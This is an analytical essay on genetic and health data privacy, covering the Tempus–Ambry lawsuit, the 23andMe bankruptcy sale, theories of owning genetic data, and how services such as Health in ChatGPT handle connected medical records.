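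The plaintiffs have more to support their claim than Ancestry's customers did. They cite the clause about "Sensitive Data", although it may not be the kind of term Scudder meant. Proskauer's account of the complaint suggests that the clause assured Tempus that a transfer needed no further notice or consent, rather than requiring a transfer. Tempus's announcement about the 3 million sequences is better evidence, since it suggests that data moved after the owner changed. HIPAA defines disclosure as giving information to anyone outside the organisation that holds it, and the Illinois act uses that definition too. If Ambry remains a separate company, letting its parent use the files could count as disclosure even though the sale did not.

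This makes the sale itself the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their claim about drug companies is stronger, because licensing records to an outside company is plainly a disclosure, and *Bridges* does not protect Tempus there. Tempus would have to rely mainly on the argument that the records were de-identified.

Illinois state courts may read the act differently, since a federal court's interpretation of state law doesn't bind them. A suit filed in one of those courts in June 2026 may soon give them the chance. According to Proskauer, it alleges that the testing company Invitae unlawfully disclosed patients' genetic information to LabCorp after LabCorp bought Invitae out of bankruptcy in 2024.

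### Whether a linked genome can be de-identified

The plaintiffs argue that DNA is unique to each person, so removing a name can never de-identify it. The experiments on surnames and relatives support that scientific claim, at least for detailed genomes. But the argument goes too far as a reading of the Illinois act, because legislators expressly allowed healthcare organisations to de-identify information covered by the act. That permission would mean almost nothing for genetic results if nobody could ever de-identify them. Legislators also adopted HIPAA's standard, which allows some risk of identification.

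Some of the plaintiffs' other evidence is weak. They point out that Ambry could tell which patients the 2020 theft affected, but a laboratory has to keep names to return results, so this doesn't show what Ambry later sent to anyone else. They also quote Tempus's claim that its software helps with "identifying patients". That software appears to search hospitals' records for people who have missed a recommended test and alert their doctors. This requires names, but AstraZeneca could support the service without receiving them.

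Tempus will find it harder to answer a narrower argument, that it does not qualify for the exemption because it followed neither of HIPAA's two methods for de-identifying data. The first method, safe harbor, is doubtful for detailed DNA data, because a genome may itself count as one of the listed identifiers. The second, expert determination, requires a written analysis. The plaintiffs believe Tempus never carried one out, partly because neither company mentions one in its marketing, which is weak evidence. If Tempus produces an analysis that took account of genealogy databases and the medical history attached to each sequence, it will be in a strong position. If it has no such analysis, a court may reject its claim to share only de-identified data without deciding whether DNA can be anonymous.

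The risk of identifying someone also depends on what the data contains. Many hereditary cancer tests read a limited set of genes, and a licensed file might contain only the one variant a doctor needed to know about, which thousands of people may share. A full sequence joined to years of dated diagnoses and treatments is far more revealing. The trial judge in *Bridges* accepted that reportedly anonymised data couldn't identify the plaintiffs, but the appeals court did not rule on that point, so Tempus can't treat it as settled.

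### What the result would mean for old samples

Hospitals and laboratories hold samples and results from patients who agreed to a test years before anyone proposed using this data to train AI. A laboratory that once checked a few genes could now sequence the whole genome from the same stored sample.

If Tempus wins on both the sale and de-identification, holders of old samples could continue much as they do now, at least under the Illinois act. They could sell the business with its archive, de-identify the data and license them for AI training without contacting patients. The archives would probably become more valuable, and patients' main protection would be the quality of an expert's analysis, which they would not see.

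Companies could manage a narrow win for the plaintiffs, based on missing paperwork or on Ambry giving its parent access. Laboratories would have to document how they de-identified their data, and buyers might keep an acquired laboratory's records separate until they had permission to use them. Crowell & Moring's *Genetic Data and Artificial Intelligence Training Following Acquisitions* (2026) already advises companies to treat AI training as a separate use and not to assume that consent to a clinical test covers it. The firm also recommends contracts that forbid customers from re-identifying anyone.

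A ruling that nobody can de-identify genetic data would be far more disruptive. Any hospital covered by the act that had licensed such data without written permission could face claims over past and future deals. To get permission, it would have to find former patients, some of whom have moved or died, and many would refuse or never reply. In the Australian screening project, only a third of those who answered would let commercial organisations use their data. Academic research would be less affected because the act has a separate exception for it, though a company might struggle to show that training a commercial product qualifies.

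The narrow outcome seems best for patients and medicine. It would allow variants to be compared between patients, and it would require companies to show how they prepared linked records before selling them. Patients still wouldn't have a choice, because only a new law or a better consent form could give them one.

### New state laws

While the litigation continues, states are also legislating. Crowell & Moring reports that Utah and South Dakota passed genetic privacy laws in early 2026. As of May, California was considering adding criminal penalties to its existing civil rules, and Connecticut, Rhode Island and West Virginia had bills on consent and on access by foreign adversaries. The firm sees state legislation moving towards more detailed consent and tighter limits on secondary use and transfer. Such limits could cover AI training even if the laws don't mention it.

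State genetic privacy laws may have little effect on a case like Ambry's. Many apply to companies that sell tests directly to consumers, as 23andMe did before its bankruptcy, while Ambry's patients usually came through a doctor. Some also exempt organisations or data that HIPAA already covers, and these exemptions vary by state. A patient's rights over the same test can therefore depend on where she lived and how she ordered it.

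From 1 January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0642* extends the protection in the state's existing act to biomarker tests, which look for measurable signs of disease, such as proteins and altered genes. That could cover more of the tests used to guide cancer treatment. The new law doesn't mention AI or specify whether selling a company counts as disclosure, and it leaves the damages unchanged. It also keeps the exemption for de-identified data and applies it to biomarkers, which gives Tempus some support for arguing that Illinois legislators still think such data can be de-identified.

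## The 23andMe bankruptcy and the claim that people own their genetic data

Tempus bought Ambry privately, and patients sued only afterwards. 23andMe, a California company that sold home DNA tests, went bankrupt in 2025 and needed a judge's permission to sell its customers' data. State governments could therefore object before the sale, and they argued that customers had rights of ownership or control over the data.

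23andMe's customers mailed in saliva and received reports on their ancestry and disease risks. The company had more than 15 million customers, about 80% of whom had agreed to take part in research, according to OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025). It also collected family trees, survey answers and medical records that customers uploaded. According to Judge Brian Walsh's *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri), hackers obtained personal data on about 7 million people in 2023, and the resulting legal claims were perhaps the biggest strain on the company's finances. 23andMe filed for bankruptcy on 23 March 2025.

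### What the bidders offered

Regeneron, a drug company, won a three-day auction among seven bidders in May. The runner-up was TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, had created to buy the business. TTAM then raised its offer, the court allowed a final round of bidding, and Regeneron did not bid again.

| Bid | Amount | Divided by 15 million customers |
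|---|---|---|
| Opening bid | $52 million | $3.47 |
| TTAM, at the auction | $146 million | $9.73 |
| Regeneron, at the auction | $256 million | $17.07 |
| TTAM, final round in June | $305 million | $20.33 |

Divided equally, the final price would therefore have come to about $20 per customer. Some 1.9 million people deleted their accounts after the bankruptcy filing, and dividing the price among the remaining 13 million or so gives $23 each. Both figures overstate the value of the data, because TTAM also bought a working business and its trade name.

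The average is also a poor guide to what one customer could have demanded. TTAM would hardly have cut its offer by $20 if one more person had left, but losing every customer in a state would have mattered more. Wojcicki testified that the customers in California and Texas alone equaled about three years of growth.

### The states' claim

On 9 June, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued 23andMe within the bankruptcy case. Their complaint, in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Adversary Proceeding Cover Sheet* (2025), starts from the principle that a bankrupt company can sell only the rights it had before bankruptcy, and that state law determines what those rights were. The states said that customers had inherent rights of ownership or control over their saliva, DNA results and personal information, and that 23andMe therefore could not transfer any of it without each customer's express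 and informed consent.

In a footnote, the states conceded that courts were still working out whether such rights were a matter of property, privacy, confidentiality or something else. The states also had fallback arguments. Several had passed laws requiring express consent before a testing company transferred genetic data, and 23andMe had told customers that their data belonged to them. Until June 2022, its privacy policy also promised not to sell individual-level information to others for research without explicit consent.

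But every version of the policy since 2007 had also warned that personal information might be included in a sale of the business. Customers had to tick a box saying they had read the policy, though they could tick it without opening the policy. Someone who did read it could reasonably have believed either side's account.

The court's privacy ombudsman, Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, was responsible for assessing how the sale would affect customers. He filed a report of more than 200 pages on 11 June, while both bidders were still competing, according to Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025). Richards could not "conclude with certainty" that the sale was consistent with 23andMe's privacy promises, and he recommended "separate, affirmative consent", according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Privacy Ombudsman Urges User Consent Pre-Data Sale* (2025). Worried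 messages from customers influenced that recommendation, according to The Record's *23andMe privacy ombudsman recommends company obtains consent for sale of customer data*.

Richards offered two alternatives. The buyer could take the data but leave each person's file unused until that person agreed, or 23andMe could notify customers and remind them that they could delete their data. He thought notice would protect customers much less.

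### Why the judge approved the sale

Walsh approved the sale on 27 June after rejecting 23andMe's argument that bankruptcy law overrode state restrictions on selling personal data if the company's privacy policy allowed such sales. This part of the ruling favours customers because, if other judges follow it, a failing company won't be able to escape a state's genetic privacy law just by filing for bankruptcy.

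California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah still opposed the sale by then. All five had laws requiring separate consent before a testing company transferred genetic data to another person or a third party. 23andMe planned to move the data into a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. Walsh accepted that the move was a transfer, but held that the laws did not cover transfers to a company's own subsidiary. He reasoned that selling the subsidiary only changed its owner, which the laws did not regulate. The court that dismissed the claim over Blackstone's purchase of Ancestry had reasoned similarly.

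The states had a point when they complained that this put form over substance. 23andMe created the subsidiary to sell it, and the result for customers was the same as in a direct sale. Walsh had a stronger practical answer, which was that 23andMe could have reorganised under TTAM's ownership without moving the data, and so without needing consent. That would have cost perhaps $20 million, and TTAM's additional privacy promises would not have applied. Requiring consent would probably only have pushed the company to take that route.

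Delay would also have hurt customers. The main creditors were people affected by the 2023 breach, and the sale was the only obvious source of money to compensate them, apart from some insurance.

Walsh relied heavily on continuity, since TTAM planned to keep the staff and the privacy policy, and nobody new would see the data. His reasoning would support a sale less strongly if a drug company bought the database to use it differently. Several states had reserved their objections to Regeneron.

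TTAM accepted conditions that included the following, some of which 23andMe announced with the deal:

- Customers could delete their data and leave research at any time, in perpetuity.
- They would receive an email about the sale at least two business days before it closed.
- TTAM would not share personal information with insurers.
- In a later bankruptcy or change of control, genetic data could go only to a qualified US organisation that adopted TTAM's privacy policies.
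- TTAM would set up a privacy advisory board within 90 days.

The court's sale order, *Order (I) Approving (A) the Debtors’ Entry into the Sale Transaction Documents* (2025), let TTAM buy the assets "free and clear" of most earlier claims, but kept customers' data subject to the privacy policies. Customers seeking damages for anything that happened before the sale had to claim them from the old company.

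Andrew Bailey, then the Missouri Attorney General, said his office had helped prevent 23andMe from "auctioning off Missourians' private genetic data to the highest bidder". The buyer was the highest bidder, but the sale did come with conditions.

### After the sale

California tried to stop the sale on appeal. A district judge found that the state had not shown a violation of its genetic privacy law (Bloomberg Law, *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal*). A federal appeals court then refused to delay the closing, and the sale went through (White and Williams, *23andMe Sale Update*). California dropped its appeal in August (Bloomberg Law, *California Drops Appeal of 23andMe’s Genetic Data Asset Sale*, 2025). No appeals court ruled on Walsh's reading of the state laws.

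TTAM now calls itself 23andMe Research Institute. The old company, renamed Chrome Holding, exists only to settle its debts. In July 2026 the Plan Administration Trust (2026), which handles those debts, asked the court to approve an $18 million settlement over the data breach with 42 governments that had claimed about $100 billion. California settled separately in October for $6 million, subject to court approval (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation*, 2026). Customers keep the right to delete their data and have their samples destroyed (Smalley, *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings*, 2026).

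*23andMe to Pay $70 Million In Victim and State Settlements* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that breach victims are due $46.75 million. Divided equally among the 6.9 million people affected, that would be just under $7 each, about a third of the $20 that TTAM paid per customer.

### What ownership would consist of

Lawyers often describe property as a bundle of separate rights. 23andMe's customers had some of them.

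| Right | What customers could do | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Access | See their reports and download their raw DNA data | Inspect everything researchers had derived from it |
| Exclude | Refuse research, or leave it later | Stay with 23andMe and block the sale |
| Transfer | Give a copy to a doctor or a genealogy site | Decide who bought the company's copy |
| Profit | Nothing | Claim part of the sale price or of research income |
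| Destroy | Delete the account and have the saliva discarded | Remove their data from finished studies |

Customers had no right to profit from their data. In 2018 the drug company GSK invested $300 million in 23andMe as part of a partnership to find drug targets in customers' data. Customers who had agreed to research received no share of the money.

The right to destroy was the most useful, and about one customer in eight used it during the bankruptcy. It did little to help people who had lost their passwords, ignored their email or died. Richards suggested deleting accounts that had been inactive for years and letting next of kin delete a dead relative's data. Walsh thought both ideas had merit but did not impose them, because he had little evidence about the company's existing practice.

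### What the courts have said about tissue

The leading American case on the ownership of human tissue is *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990). In 1976, doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles removed John Moore's spleen to treat his leukaemia. His doctor used his cells to develop a valuable cell line, which the university patented. The doctor also had Moore return for years to give more samples without telling him why. California's supreme court held that a doctor must disclose any financial interest in a patient's tissue, but it refused to let Moore sue for the taking of his property.

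The majority worried that recognizing a property claim would make scientists liable for unknowingly using someone's cells without permission. It also considered the patented cell line distinct from the cells taken from Moore's body. Justice Broussard pointed out in a separate opinion that the university could certainly have sued a thief who stole the cells from the laboratory. The ruling therefore prevented Moore from claiming the cells as his property but let others claim them.

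In *Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital* (2003), families affected by Canavan disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, had given a researcher tissue, money and help in finding other families. The researcher identified the gene, and the hospital patented it and charged for tests. A federal judge in Florida dismissed the families' property claim because they had donated the tissue voluntarily. The judge allowed their claim that the hospital had unfairly kept a benefit they provided, known as unjust enrichment. The parties then settled.

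Henrietta Lacks's estate used the same theory, unjust enrichment, when it sued the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher in 2021. Doctors in Baltimore had taken cells from her cervical tumour without her permission in 1951, and laboratories around the world still grow them. The estate and Thermo Fisher settled in 2023 on confidential terms, and the estate has also sued other companies. Settlements like these can bring a family money, but they set no precedent.

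Unjust enrichment suits pooled data better than property law does in one respect, because a court can order payment without giving anyone a veto. But it may be hard to apply to millions of people who each contributed very little and agreed to the terms.

### States that call DNA property

Some legislatures have gone further than the courts. A 2004 Alaska law makes a DNA sample and the results of analysing it the exclusive property of the person tested. Someone whose rights are violated can claim $5,000 on top of actual losses, or $100,000 if the violator profited. Florida also describes test results as the tested person's exclusive property. Since 2021 it has been a crime there to sell or transfer another person's DNA sample or results without express consent, even if that person agreed to the original test.

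Texas law gives customers of home testing companies a property right in their samples and results, and "exclusive control" over their use and disclosure. In the 23andMe case, the state argued that exclusive control meant nobody could disclose the data until the customer said yes. Judge Walsh disagreed because he thought people exercise control by acting, and a customer could refuse at the start, opt out later or delete the account. He also thought the state's reading would conflict with another part of the law, which lets companies share data with their suppliers without separate consent.

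Walsh added that the sale took no property from Texans, because 23andMe was selling only its own interest and customers kept whatever they had owned before. On this reading, a Texan's property right amounts to little more than the right to delete her data, which customers everywhere already had. This is one bankruptcy judge's interpretation, and a Texas court could reach another, but it is discouraging for anyone who expects property rights to give people a veto.

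### What companies hold instead

Companies don't clearly own the facts in a genome either, though they control genetic data in other ways. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that copyright does not protect facts, and in 2013 that nobody can patent naturally occurring DNA merely by isolating it.

Contracts give companies permission to use people's genetic data. Trade secret law lets companies sue anyone who steals valuable information that they have taken reasonable steps to keep secret, though not someone who independently tests the same people. Myriad Genetics lost a 2013 case over patents on two breast cancer genes, but it still had a private database of variants from its years as the main provider of tests. European law also has a database right, which the United States lacks. It lets a company that invests substantially in assembling a database stop others from extracting large parts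 of it for 15 years.

Together these let a company keep rivals out, charge for access and sell the collection, which is most of what an owner would want. The customer has a contract written by the company, and usually can't enforce it against a stranger who obtains the data. This imbalance is the best starting point for arguing that people should own their genetic data.

### The case for ownership

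Jessica Roberts, an American law professor, argues for ownership of genetic data in *Progressive Genetic Ownership* (2018). She says that consent rules, privacy laws and bans on discrimination each leave gaps that property rights could help fill. A person who owned her genetic data could sue someone who took it, even if they had no contract and she couldn't prove that she had lost a job or an insurance policy.

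Roberts defends ownership by drawing on progressive property, a school of thought that judges property rules by whether they help people live well and treat each other fairly, and that accepts that owners have obligations. She does not defend ownership mainly as a way to make money. On the progressive view, ownership could recognise a person's close connection to her genome while limiting what she could do with it.

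Others argue on grounds of fairness that if 23andMe's database was worth selling, the people who supplied it deserved part of the price. At $20 each, the payments would probably change few lives. Equal shares would also underpay the few people whose genomes are especially useful, such as someone with a rare mutation that protects against heart disease. Individual bargaining would pay those few much more and nearly everyone else less, so it would probably do more to reward biological luck than to reduce inequality.

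### The objections and the replies

Relatives share much of their DNA, so it isn't obvious why one of them should own it. Giving each relative a veto would quickly stop people from sharing at all. Suppose a woman wants to contribute her genome, and each of her two parents, two siblings and two children has a 90% chance of agreeing. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all six agree is

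0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

Natalie Ram, another law professor, replies in *DNA by the Entirety* (2015), which the states cited, that property law already lets relatives own things together. She compares genetic data to a form of marital ownership in which neither spouse can sell or give away the home alone. The comparison shows that shared ownership is possible, but given the arithmetic, it would probably have to fall well short of giving every relative a veto. Ordinary consent doesn't solve the problem either, because it ignores relatives.

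Another objection to ownership is that people could sell their data. A person short of money might sign away her genome for $20, and the buyer could then resell it without asking her. Privacy rights are often safer because people can't permanently give them up. Defenders of ownership answer that the law restricts the sale of many things, such as kidneys, which Americans may donate but not sell. Legislators could likewise let people license their data while keeping the right to withdraw. That would address the danger, but ownership without the right to sell starts to look like a privacy right.

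Barbara Evans argues in *Much Ado About Data Ownership* (2011) that owning their data might leave people with roughly the protection they had before. She reasons that even landowners lack absolute control, because a government can take land for public use if it pays fair compensation, and that legislators would probably allow similar exceptions for important research. The outcome for Texas's property right fits her prediction well, although Walsh reached it by interpreting a statute, not by applying a public-use exception.

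In *Genetic Property* (2016), Jorge Contreras argues that consent rules already work somewhat like property, because participants can refuse a use or withdraw, and that these vetoes can obstruct research. He would rely more on a liability rule, which lets researchers go ahead without the prior permission a property rule requires, but makes them pay if the use causes harm or breaks the rules.

Contreras's approach would make large AI projects much easier, since nobody would have to trace millions of people. It suits harms that money can repair, but it does little for people who object to the research itself, or whose genomes have leaked, because payment can't make a genome secret again. Defenders of ownership also argue that research has continued even though people have the right to refuse, and that the law could protect scientists who use data in good faith, which would address the court's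 main concern in *Moore*.

Critics of individual property in genetic data have the better argument, mostly because its defenders have to remove so much of what ownership normally includes to make it safe. But the defenders are right that customers need rights they can enforce against people they never dealt with. A statute like Illinois's can create those rights without calling anyone an owner.

### Who owns something made from other people's data

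Even if people owned their raw data, they would not necessarily own a risk score or an AI model made from it. The doctrine of accession deals with a similar problem in physical goods. In *Wetherbee v. Green* (1871), a man cut down another man's trees, apparently believing he had permission, and turned timber worth about $25 into barrel hoops worth nearly $700. Michigan's supreme court held that if he had acted in good faith, he could keep the hoops but would owe the value of the timber. Someone who knowingly takes another's materials generally can't keep the product, however much work went into it.

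Courts developed accession for physical goods, so applying it to data is only an analogy. If a company calculates a customer's polygenic risk score, accession would probably give the company the score and require it to pay her a small sum for her data. That seems wrong because the score is a prediction about her own health. Unlike the timber owner, who had no personal stake in the barrel hoops, the customer has good reason to want to see the score and control who else sees it. Rights of access and confidentiality serve her better than a dispute over who made the score.

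Accession fits a trained model more closely. Suppose a company trains a model worth $1 billion on data from 10 million people, and that the data account for the same share of its value as the timber did of the hoops':

$1 billion × 25 ÷ 700 ≈ $36 million, or about $3.60 each

The developer would keep the model and owe each contributor very little. These figures are invented, and real genetic data would be harder to value than timber, which had a market price. Genetic data rarely sell openly, and the bids for 23andMe rose almost sixfold in about a month. Training also doesn't use up the data, so contributors lose nothing that a company could replace. A licence fee would therefore be a more sensible measure of what they are owed than the cost of lost materials.

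If the company had knowingly taken the data without permission, accession would favour handing over the model. The US regulator's orders to delete models also deprive a wrongdoer of the product, but nobody else receives it. If the model were handed over instead, someone would have to decide who gets it. When people's grain is mixed in one silo, the law can treat them as joint owners in proportion to what each put in. If the same rule applied to a model, ten million joint owners would need some way to make decisions together.

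### Cooperatives and trusts

In a data cooperative, people pool their data in an organisation that they control, usually with one vote each. The cooperative can negotiate with a drug company or an AI developer for all of them, which gives members bargaining power that none of them has alone. Evans is sceptical of individual ownership but proposes something close to this in *Barbarians at the Gate* (2016): health data commons, in which groups of people set the rules for their shared data. Members would accept the group's decisions and have no individual veto, so those in the minority would have to leave to keep their data out of research they disliked.

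In a data trust, trustees make the decisions and have a legal duty to act for the people whose data they hold. Richards recommended something similar for 23andMe, asking that the buyer promise never to use data against customers' best interests. Walsh called the idea creative but impractical, because he couldn't establish who would decide what the duty required, who could enforce it, or where. Trust law has answers to all three questions. Trustees decide, and beneficiaries can take them to court. For a charitable trust, a state's attorney general can usually sue as well.

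A trust would also have helped in the bankruptcy. Creditors generally can't claim property that a failed company held in trust for someone else. David and Richard Winickoff proposed a charitable trust for genetic biobanks in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2003. If 23andMe had put its customers' samples and data into such a trust from the start, its creditors might have been able to sell the testing business but not the database. But the company would have been worth less to investors, which helps explain why start-ups rarely do this.

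The Swiss cooperative MIDATA was founded in 2015 by researchers and others connected with two Swiss universities. People stored copies of their health data in personal accounts and chose which projects could use them. They could also become voting members. MIDATA did not pay people for data, because its founders wanted members to contribute for the common good. It reinvested any surplus in the organisation and research. In 2018 it supported a pollen allergy study with University Hospital Zurich, in which thousands of people recorded symptoms on their phones.

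MIDATA shows that a cooperative can run research while leaving individuals in control. But an allergy diary is far less sensitive than a genome, and thousands of users are a small fraction of 23andMe's millions. LunaDNA, an American company, offered people shares in exchange for their genomic and health data, and closed in 2024. Neither example shows that people would join a large genomic cooperative or that it could support itself.

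Money would have been the immediate obstacle to a customer buyout of 23andMe. If one in ten of the remaining 13 million customers had formed a cooperative to match TTAM's bid, each would have had to pay about $235 for a business that was still losing money.

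## Wearables, health apps and AI assistants that link to medical records

In a data cooperative, members decide together how others may use their data. A consumer AI service lets each person combine her data for her own benefit, but the company sets the terms. OpenAI announced such a service on 7 January 2026 in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) and first offered it to a limited group. On 23 July it began offering a revised version, Health in ChatGPT, to American adults.

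Suppose Elena wears an Oura ring, which tracks her sleep and heart rate. She has bought blood tests from Function Health, and her hospital record includes a genetic test for inherited cancer risk. The ring sends its readings to Oura's app, which passes some of them to Apple Health, the iPhone's store of health data. ChatGPT reads them there, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Function Health connects to ChatGPT directly. Her hospital can also connect directly if it uses records software from Epic or Oracle Health, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. OpenAI lists no connection to DNA-testing companies, so her genetic result can reach ChatGPT only through her hospital record or if she uploads it herself.

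### How OpenAI's promise about training changed

OpenAI changed its terms several times during the service's first year. The main changes appear in *What is ChatGPT Health?* (2026), *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* and its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Training | Permission to use connected data |
|---|---|---|
| January | No training on Health chats, files or memories | Health chats stay in a separate space |
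| 23 July | No training on connected data or on conversations that use them, whatever the user's settings | By default, ChatGPT asks each time |
| 14 September | No announced change | For new connections, ChatGPT by default asks only before sensitive actions |
| 19 November | No training on synced data, but possible training on conversations that refer to them | No announced change |

Under the November notice, OpenAI treats a medical record differently from a conversation about it. If Elena's hospital sends ChatGPT a cholesterol reading, OpenAI promises not to train its main models on that reading. But if she asks what the reading means and the reply repeats it, OpenAI may use the conversation to improve its models if her settings allow it. In July, OpenAI still ruled out training on such conversations, whatever her settings. Because people connect their records to discuss them, a promise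 that covers only the synced record protects her less than it seems to.

OpenAI justified the September change by reporting that more than 70% of Health users already let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time. That is a good reason to offer the setting, but a weaker reason to make it the default for people who haven't chosen it.

OpenAI says it does not sell users' personal data. It may share the data with contractors, and it may disclose them to meet legal obligations, to prevent fraud or protect safety, or in connection with a business transaction. So if OpenAI sold the service, Elena could face much the same problem as 23andMe's customers.

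Deleting the data takes several steps:

| What Elena does | What OpenAI deletes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnects her hospital | The synced record, within 30 days | Conversations that quote it |
| Deletes a conversation | That conversation | The synced record, and memories ChatGPT saved from the conversation |
| Asks for deletion through the privacy portal | Personal data covered by her request | Copies held by her hospital, Oura and Function Health |

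The notice contains no promise about models already trained on a conversation she later deletes. As with research data, deleting the conversation would not by itself change those models' weights.

### Where HIPAA stops

Elena's hospital must still protect its own copy of her record under HIPAA. The law normally doesn't cover the copy in ChatGPT, because OpenAI is providing a service to her and not to the hospital. HIPAA also gives her a right to obtain her record and have it sent to an app she chooses, and the hospital is generally not responsible for what the app then does with it.

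HIPAA can apply to data in one of a company's products but not in another. OpenAI offers hospitals a product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, that supports HIPAA compliance. It does not offer the consumer version under the contract that HIPAA requires between a hospital and its contractors. HIPAA applies if Elena's doctor enters a test result into the hospital product under such a contract, but not if Elena enters the same result into her own account.

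Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, calls this loss of protection dangerous in an article excerpted in EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026). The article warns that OpenAI can update its terms at any time, and the November notice supports this. But it overstates the case when it says that only those terms govern the data, because federal consumer protection law and some state laws still apply.

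### The Federal Trade Commission and the breach rule

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including broken privacy promises. It also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which covers many health apps outside HIPAA. The rule applies to electronic health records that can draw information from several sources and that a company manages mainly for the individual, which closely describes Health in ChatGPT.

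Under the rule, a breach includes a company's own unauthorised disclosure of data as well as theft by hackers. The company must tell the people affected and the FTC, usually within 60 days. If the breach affects at least 500 residents of a state, the company must also tell the media there.

The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, against GoodRx, which offers drug discounts and online medical appointments. The agency alleged that GoodRx had sent information about users' prescriptions and health conditions to Facebook, Google and other companies after promising not to. GoodRx paid $1.5 million without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to stop sharing health data for advertising. The ban on sharing probably mattered more than the penalty, which came to about three cents for each of the more than 55 million people who had visited or used GoodRx's services since 2017.

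The breach rule concerns people who obtain data without authorisation, so it would do little about AI training inside OpenAI. The FTC's power over deceptive and unfair practices is more relevant. In 2023 the FTC accused the DNA-testing company Vitagene of changing its privacy policy to allow wider sharing of data it had already collected, without properly notifying customers or getting their consent. Vitagene paid $75,000 to settle that and other charges.

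That case makes the timing of Elena's conversations important. OpenAI's November notice doesn't specify whether it covers conversations from before 19 November. If OpenAI trained on a conversation from August, when it had promised not to whatever her settings were, the FTC would have a fairly strong argument that OpenAI needed her express consent. The argument would be weaker for a conversation from December, particularly if OpenAI had clearly told her about the change.

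### Washington's consent rule

Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, protects Elena more directly if she lives in that state. A company must have her consent to collect her health data unless it needs the data to provide something she asked for. The act's definition of collecting includes inferring and processing data. The act also requires separate consent for any sharing that isn't needed to provide the service, and a signed authorisation before anyone sells the data.

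Consent under the act must be a clear, voluntary action, and accepting general terms of use does not count. A company that wants to use health data for a purpose missing from its health privacy policy must disclose the new purpose and get consent first. OpenAI acknowledges that some information in Health may fall under this act and a similar one in Nevada.

OpenAI needs Elena's cholesterol reading to answer her question about it, but it doesn't need to train a future model on the conversation, so it would probably need her consent for training. If the training setting were on by default, it would be hard to describe her leaving it on as a clear action on her part. Asking her separately when she connected her records would satisfy the act much more easily.

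Washington residents can sue under the state's My Health My Data Act, but they generally have to show an injury to their business or property, so a privacy violation that cost them no money may not be enough. The first private suit under the act, *Maxwell v. Amazon.com*, filed in February 2025, alleges that Amazon's software inside other companies' apps collected location data that could reveal people's health. Even a ruling for the plaintiff might not settle how the act applies to AI training.

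### What a research consent adds

Google's WEAR-ME study collected much the same kinds of data as Elena's account, but under a research consent. Metwally, Heydari and colleagues enrolled 4,416 Americans through a Google app and analysed data from the 1,165 who supplied complete, usable Fitbit or Pixel Watch data, blood tests and questionnaires (*Insulin Resistance Prediction From Wearables and Routine Blood Biomarkers*, 2025).

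The aim was to predict insulin resistance, a condition that often precedes type 2 diabetes. The researchers measured it with a standard formula:

HOMA-IR = fasting insulin × fasting glucose ÷ 405

Someone with an insulin level of 15 and a glucose level of 100, in the usual American units, scores about 3.7, which is above the study's cutoff of 2.9 for insulin resistance. The study's model estimated this score without an insulin test, using wearable data, routine blood results and personal details such as age and weight. It correctly identified 76% of the insulin-resistant participants and 84% of the others. Since 300 of the 1,165 participants were insulin resistant, the model gave about 228 correct warnings and 138 false alarms, so roughly five in eight warnings were correct.

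| | WEAR-ME | Health in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Electronic consent to a described study | Company terms, plus permission to connect each source |
| Outside review | An ethics board approved the study | No ethics board has to approve the service |
| Period of data | Up to three months before joining, and the length of the study | Continues until the user disconnects |
| Purpose | Research and publications, according to the study team | Providing the service, and improving models if settings allow |

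The WEAR-ME consent still left Google considerable freedom in how it used the data. In its invitation, *New Fitbit study explores metabolic health*, Google told people that their data would help it develop algorithms to assess metabolic health. 9to5Google reported that the data would be used only for research and to develop better products, and would not be sold or used for advertising.

Researchers soon used the data for more than predicting insulin resistance. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) describes seven tests of an AI health assistant that used the data, and *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) describes an AI system that searched them for new signs of disease. Both uses fit within "research and publications", but a volunteer might not have expected either. *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables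 and Blood Biomarkers* (2026) presents an estimate of how old a person's body seems, based on data from volunteers recruited through the same app.

Research consent is therefore not always more specific than a company's terms. Its advantages are that an outside board reviews the plan and researchers can't simply rewrite the agreement. Google requires researchers who use its Health API, a tool for collecting users' data, to get separate informed consent before using that data for a new study or purpose, unless the law exempts them. OpenAI has made no comparable commitment to Elena.

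Research consent also doesn't replace a device maker's terms. The All of Us Research Program warns people in its wearables study that Fitbit will handle their data under its own terms of service and privacy policy. Those terms still apply to a volunteer who leaves the study but keeps wearing the Fitbit.

### Whether users read the terms

*Privacy in consumer wearable technologies* (Doherty, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of 17 manufacturers. The policies averaged 6,113 words, or about 26 minutes' reading. The longest, from the fitness band company WHOOP, was 12,125 words, or about 52 minutes. Elena has agreements with Oura, Apple, Function Health and OpenAI. If each were of average length, she would need about an hour and three-quarters to read them, and would have to reread any that changed.

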